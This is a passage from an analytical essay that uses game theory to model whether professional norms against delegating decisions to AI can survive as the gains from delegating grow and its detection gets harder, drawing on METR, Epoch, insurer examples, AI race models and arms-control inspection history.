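Once errors are rare, a tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the chance of discovery almost tenfold. Checking every citation would at most double that chance. The number of cases can still rise for a while even as each user's chance of being caught falls, because more people use AI and courts have learned what to look for.

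The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A database search is enough to show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. After someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

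Errors also become weaker evidence of who did the work. An invented court decision strongly suggests AI use because lawyers seldom make one up themselves, but a misread case is weaker evidence because people misread cases too. If AI systems come to make the same mistakes as people, and equally often, the likelihood ratio of a mistake falls to 1, and finding one is no evidence of whether anyone delegated the work.

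### What delegation gains

AI systems can now take over much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

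With a success rate of one half, a person who delegates a 27-hour task still has to find out whether it worked. Someone can check the answers to METR's harder tasks, but many decisions that a norm might reserve for people, such as whom to hire or how to sentence an offender, have no agreed answer. METR's results therefore show rapid growth in what people can delegate, but not how good the resulting decisions would be.

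Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This drop hardly changes the temptation to delegate a single question. If an answer saves a professional ten minutes worth $10, the net gain rises only from $9.70 to almost $10. Lower prices matter more for long tasks and for decisions so numerous that the AI bill used to be an obstacle.

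Studies of programmers measure the gain more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers can meet a target for pull requests partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

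Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, so faster coding may simply leave more work waiting for those steps.

The temptation to delegate depends on what whoever delegates stands to gain. A developer whose manager counts pull requests may benefit from the full doubling, even if the firm releases little more software. A firm that competes on finished products benefits only from the extra releases. Either may also delegate because others do. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work.

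Outside programming, the figures for time saved are mostly people's own estimates. In the survey for Microsoft, AI saved British workers an estimated 7.75 hours a week on administrative tasks, according to Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions*. Even an accurate figure would not be enough to calculate g, which compares the gain from defecting with the benefit each person gets when everyone shows restraint. That benefit depends on how much people value having a human make the decision, which none of these studies measured.

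## What the models predict for a norm against AI delegation

Nobody can calculate g for a real norm against AI delegation, because there is no measure of what people gain from keeping decisions in human hands. The models can still show which changes would endanger such a norm and what its failure would look like.

### The norm as a repeated game

In a simple example, ten insurers agree that a person will decide every disputed claim. They may use AI to sort documents and draft letters, but not to decide whether to pay. The insurers are the players, and each quarter is a round. Restraint means paying more in salaries and taking longer to decide claims. An insurer that secretly delegates the decisions to AI can use the money it saves to undercut the others.

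Suppose each insurer earns $2 million more a quarter when all ten keep to the agreement than when all ten delegate, because customers trust insurers more if they can argue with a person. This difference counts as 1 in the model. If a lone delegator would earn another $2 million on top of that, g is 1, and if it would earn another $6 million, g is 3. The temptation also grows if customers care less about who decides. If the benefit of mutual restraint fell to $1 million, a g of 1 would become 2 without any change in AI.

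The other insurers cannot see whether a person or an AI decided a claim, because the letter looks the same either way. They can see how quickly a rival settles claims, how many people it employs and how often its customers complain. Complaints are a public signal if an ombudsman publishes them, but a private one if each insurer hears only rumours from its own customers. The insurers can respond to a suspected breach by abandoning the agreement, which punishes everyone, or they can punish only the suspect by fining it or taking away its right to advertise human decisions.

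*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the same temptation in much of the economy. It argues that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then fall behind, perhaps so far that they could not compete. States would feel similar pressure from rival states. In the model's terms, g rises because delegation pays more, and l rises because a firm that holds back alone may be ruined.

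Kulveit and colleagues worry less about lost customers than about people losing influence over economies and states. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government funded by income taxes needs productive citizens, and its officials can refuse an order. Delegation gradually weakens this dependence. Everyone shares the resulting loss of influence, so a firm that delegates bears almost none of the harm it causes. That would make delegation a prisoner's dilemma with very many players.

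The argument is qualitative, with no estimate of the payoffs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the temptation to delegate might stop growing, and a norm that holds today could continue to hold.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) explains more exactly how one person's delegation can hurt another. In its model, workers lose pay when their output falls below the average. Suppose ten workers each produce 10 units, and each loses half a unit of pay for every unit of shortfall. If one uses AI to produce 15, the average rises to 10.5 and the other nine each lose 0.25 units of pay. If all ten use AI, nobody falls behind or gets ahead, but they all bear any harm from relying on it. Fear of falling behind therefore pushes workers to adopt more AI than would be best for them as a group.

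### Two moderate changes that end a norm together

The earlier formula for a public good-or-bad signal, V = 1 − g/(L − 1), shows how stronger temptation and weaker detection combine. The figures in this table are invented for illustration, and all use a false alarm rate, q, of 0.05.

| | Alarm rate (r) | Likelihood ratio (L) | g | Best payoff (V) | Smallest delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
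| Only the temptation grows | 0.4 | 8 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Only detection weakens | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Both change | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | None |

Either change alone leaves the players with more than half the benefit of full restraint, but the two together leave nothing. The share of the benefit lost to false alarms is g/(L − 1), which starts at 1/7. Tripling g raises it to 3/7. Halving r instead cuts L − 1 from 7 to 3, which raises the share to 1/3. Both changes together raise it to 3/3, the whole benefit. An observer who had seen the norm survive a much stronger temptation might reasonably think it robust, but a fall in detection that it would have survived before would now end it.

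Both changes are plausible for AI delegation, since AI systems are taking on longer tasks and making fewer telltale errors. Nobody knows how large either change is for any particular norm.

With a fixed discount factor, cooperation collapses more abruptly than the formula for V suggests. Suppose delta is 0.95 and g is already 3. As r drops from 0.4 to about 0.36, the best payoff falls from 0.57 to 0.51, about half the possible benefit. If r drops any further, even abandoning the agreement for good after the first bad signal no longer deters delegation, and the best payoff falls straight to 0.

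These results assume that every member is punished after a bad signal. If the insurers had a separate signal about each member, with the error rates in the last row, they could fine only the suspect and share out the money. The norm could then survive, but each fine would have to be 20 times a member's quarterly benefit from the agreement, or $40 million in the example. Delta would have to be at least 0.95 for members to be willing to pay.

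### Predictions and what would count against them

If a norm against delegation rests on the threat of punishment, restraint should hold up fairly well as delegation becomes more profitable or harder to detect, then collapse after a further small change. It would be evidence against this prediction if delegation in similar groups rose steadily with the gain from it, with no range in which a small change had a large effect. It would also be evidence against the theory if tempted people kept restraining themselves for years when a bad signal was clearly less than 1 + g times as likely after a breach as without one.

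A national survey could not show whether the norm collapses suddenly or gradually. If a thousand workplaces each have a different breaking point, average compliance will decline smoothly even if the norm collapses suddenly in every one. Researchers would need to follow individual groups and rule out other causes of a sudden change, such as the release of a much better AI system. Even then, the breaking point will probably be blurred, as it was in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment with noisy prices.

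The models also predict that a working norm will keep producing false accusations. If people delegate 2% of decisions, and the rates at the start of the illustration apply to each decision, only about 14% of the alarms will point to real delegation. The share of accusations that are false rises as people delegate less. The harm may also fall unevenly, as it did when early text detectors often wrongly flagged essays by non-native speakers of English.

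Researchers could measure how often monitors wrongly flag human decisions by submitting decisions they know people made and counting how many are flagged. The prediction would fail if a norm lasted without innocent people being penalised, even though the evidence was poor and the temptation to delegate was strong. It would also fail if a group stopped acting on doubtful evidence and delegation did not increase.

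As the number of actors grows, collective sanctions should fail before targeted ones. Suppose the starting rates apply separately to each insurer, g is 1, and a flag on any insurer ends the agreement for all. Two insurers can then keep 71% of the benefit of restraint, five can keep 21%, and seven can keep none. Waiting for several flags would help only very patient members, as the results for large groups showed. The prediction would be wrong if large agreements whose only sanction was ending the agreement outlasted similar ones that penalised individual members. Agreements in which the evidence of a breach is unmistakable would not be a fair test.

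The models predict that restraint will last longest in small groups whose members can identify one another and have their decisions checked individually. A panel of judges who must each defend their rulings under questioning should therefore resist delegating to AI for longer than anonymous reviewers on a large website, particularly if the site publishes only an estimate of how many reviews come from AI. If the reviewers had as much to gain from delegating and held back just as long, that would be evidence against the theory.

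Small groups may also hold together because their members are friends or share values. A better test would change how members are monitored without changing who belongs to the group. For example, a professional body could begin auditing named members in a random half of its branches, while the other branches continued to receive only totals. If delegation stayed the same in both halves, evidence about each member would matter less than the models imply.

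### Where the game may not fit

Some people decline to delegate decisions to AI because they enjoy the work or believe that a person ought to decide. If they would decline even when nobody could find out, their restraint does not depend on monitoring. Weaker scruples can also help sustain the norm. If breaking an agreement that others are keeping feels as bad as losing one round of its benefits, the temptation in the last row of the illustration falls from 3 to 2, and the best payoff rises from 0 to 0.33.

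The theory therefore applies to people who would delegate if they were sure they would not be caught. Researchers could estimate how many such people there are by comparing how often people delegate when others can see them and when others cannot. Competition may change that number. If conscientious firms lose business, they will shrink or close while less scrupulous firms grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to delegate to be replaced by those who give in.

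A more serious difficulty is that punishment may come too late to undo the gain from delegating. In the standard model, the players face the same game in every round, whatever happened before. A real firm that delegates early might win customers or collect data that it keeps after the others catch up. Suppose this lead is worth h in every later round, even after the agreement has ended. With perfect monitoring and the grim trigger, restraint then requires

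**delta ≥ g/(1 + g − h).**

With g = 1, the smallest delta is 0.5 if there is no lasting lead, 0.67 if h is 0.5 and 0.91 if h is 0.9. If h reaches 1, the lead is worth as much as the agreement, and no amount of patience is enough to sustain the norm. Better detection would not help, because this calculation already assumes that everyone sees the breach immediately. The others would have to take away the lead, for instance by making the delegator give up the customers it had won.

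Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar problem between two firms that develop AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. If capabilities run ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. A firm that secretly races can build a lead until the lag has passed, and its rival cannot remove that lead by racing in response.

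When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace at any detection lag. When it is high enough, they can do so at every lag, because neither would want to race even if the other held back. At intermediate risk, they can do so only up to a maximum lag. With the profit figures from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk above the safety threshold, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum lag about seven times as long. Most AI delegation carries no such shared danger for the firm that delegates, so it probably belongs with the low-risk cases, where quick detection does little good if the lead lasts.

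Firms may also lose the ability to stop delegating. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over. After a few years of delegation, the insurers might have nobody left who could judge a disputed claim. In that case, they could not restart their agreement after a false alarm, whereas Green and Porter's firms can resume theirs after a price war.

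Delegation also may not harm anyone else. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which some players could let an AI system bargain for them. Players who did so earned an average surplus of 0.201, while the unassisted players in those games earned 0.218. The unassisted players did not suffer, and Zhu et al. see reluctance to delegate as the real obstacle to a good outcome for everyone. But they warn that handing over control may weaken the social feedback that keeps people cooperating over longer periods, an effect that short games cannot measure.

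Anyone applying these models must first show that the members would be worse off if everyone delegated to AI than if everyone refrained. Otherwise, there is no prisoner's dilemma. The norm would only waste the gains from AI, and its members would lose nothing if it collapsed.

The models help predict whether members can sustain restraint, but they don't show whether it would be good for society, because restraint that benefits the members may harm others. Ten insurers who agree not to use a cheaper method look a lot like a cartel, and their customers might prefer lower premiums to a human decision. Fudenberg and Koh note a similar worry among critics of a slowdown in AI development, that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

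AI could also help uphold the norm by making checks cheaper and more accurate. In the last row of the illustration, halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% would bring L back to 8 and the best payoff back to 0.57. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers AI agents whose built-in limits prevent them from defecting. If others can recognise such an agent, its limits serve as a commitment, so they do not have to infer afterwards what it did.

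The insurers could all adopt a system that gathers evidence on a claim but refuses to recommend a decision. It would be easier to check that a rival had installed this system than to check thousands of its claims. But a claims handler could still ask another chatbot for a decision on a phone. And if the insurers let an AI system decide who had broken the agreement, they would be delegating a decision about punishment, which they might also want to leave to people.

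### Knowing who complies and knowing who is ahead

Some information about rivals makes competitors more reckless, so better monitoring does not always help an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is its safety level. A team's enmity measures how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

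The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Teams that know both capabilities can see when the race is close, and the leader then has to cut its safety to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's chooses a safety level of only 0.3. When enmity is low and skimping on safety matters more than capability, as in the second row, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge but still more dangerous than no knowledge.

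This result concerns knowledge of capability, but a norm depends on knowledge of compliance. The teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to one another's choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that questions about observing rivals' behaviour do not arise in such a model. The insurers face both kinds of information. A report on how much money each could save by delegating might convince them all that the others were about to delegate, but a report on whether each had kept its promise would give them a reason to keep it.

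The danger of knowing capabilities also depends on how much luck affects the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the highest score does not always win. Public knowledge of capabilities is then less risky than private knowledge, unless a small lead is almost certain to decide the race. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, which lowers the risk more than rivals who discover that they are close raise it.

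News about compliance can do harm when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a dangerous technology. Each can stop permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If news is very slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, because the first to stop would wait too long for its rival to follow. But with faster news, a firm also loses less by continuing until its rival has stopped.

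In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop, and the discount rate is 10% a year. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other, they can stop together, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile. With delays in between, both keep racing until disaster. The example assumes an extremely high risk of disaster, so the pattern is more informative than the exact delays. The pattern matters most for a norm that people try to establish after delegation has become common, when each may want to see the others give it up first.

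### Inspections that reveal too much

It is hard to check compliance without also learning about capability. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but if they reveal too much, the inspecting side may do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping to the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe to allow, no deal is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

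Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s and early 2000s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the United States try to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production.

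AI delegation is more like the aircraft than the battleships, because the same chatbot can draft an insurer's letters and decide its claims. To find out whether it had decided any claims, an auditor might want to read internal messages and question staff. The audit would also expose customer records, the insurer's rules for settling claims and any weaknesses that a rival or a claimant's lawyer could use. An insurer might therefore refuse it even if it had never delegated a decision.

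Inspections can sometimes reveal less and still work. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman show that monitoring never has to be perfect, because both sides lose something if the deal ends. They also suggest using a third party that reports only whether each side has complied. This works only if both sides trust the third party, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

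The insurers could hire an outside auditor to pick claims at random, ask the people who signed the decisions to explain them, and publish only whether each insurer passed. Some delegators would escape detection by memorising the AI system's reasons, but the auditor would only need to catch enough of them to make delegation not worth the risk.

A broader rule would be easier to enforce. Coe and Vaynman observe that if the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, they could have spotted a rival preparing for mechanised war much more easily, but the ban would have badly harmed their civilian economies. The insurers could likewise ban AI from their claims departments altogether, but they would then also lose its help with sorting and drafting, and each would have more to gain by cheating. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to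 get around it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.
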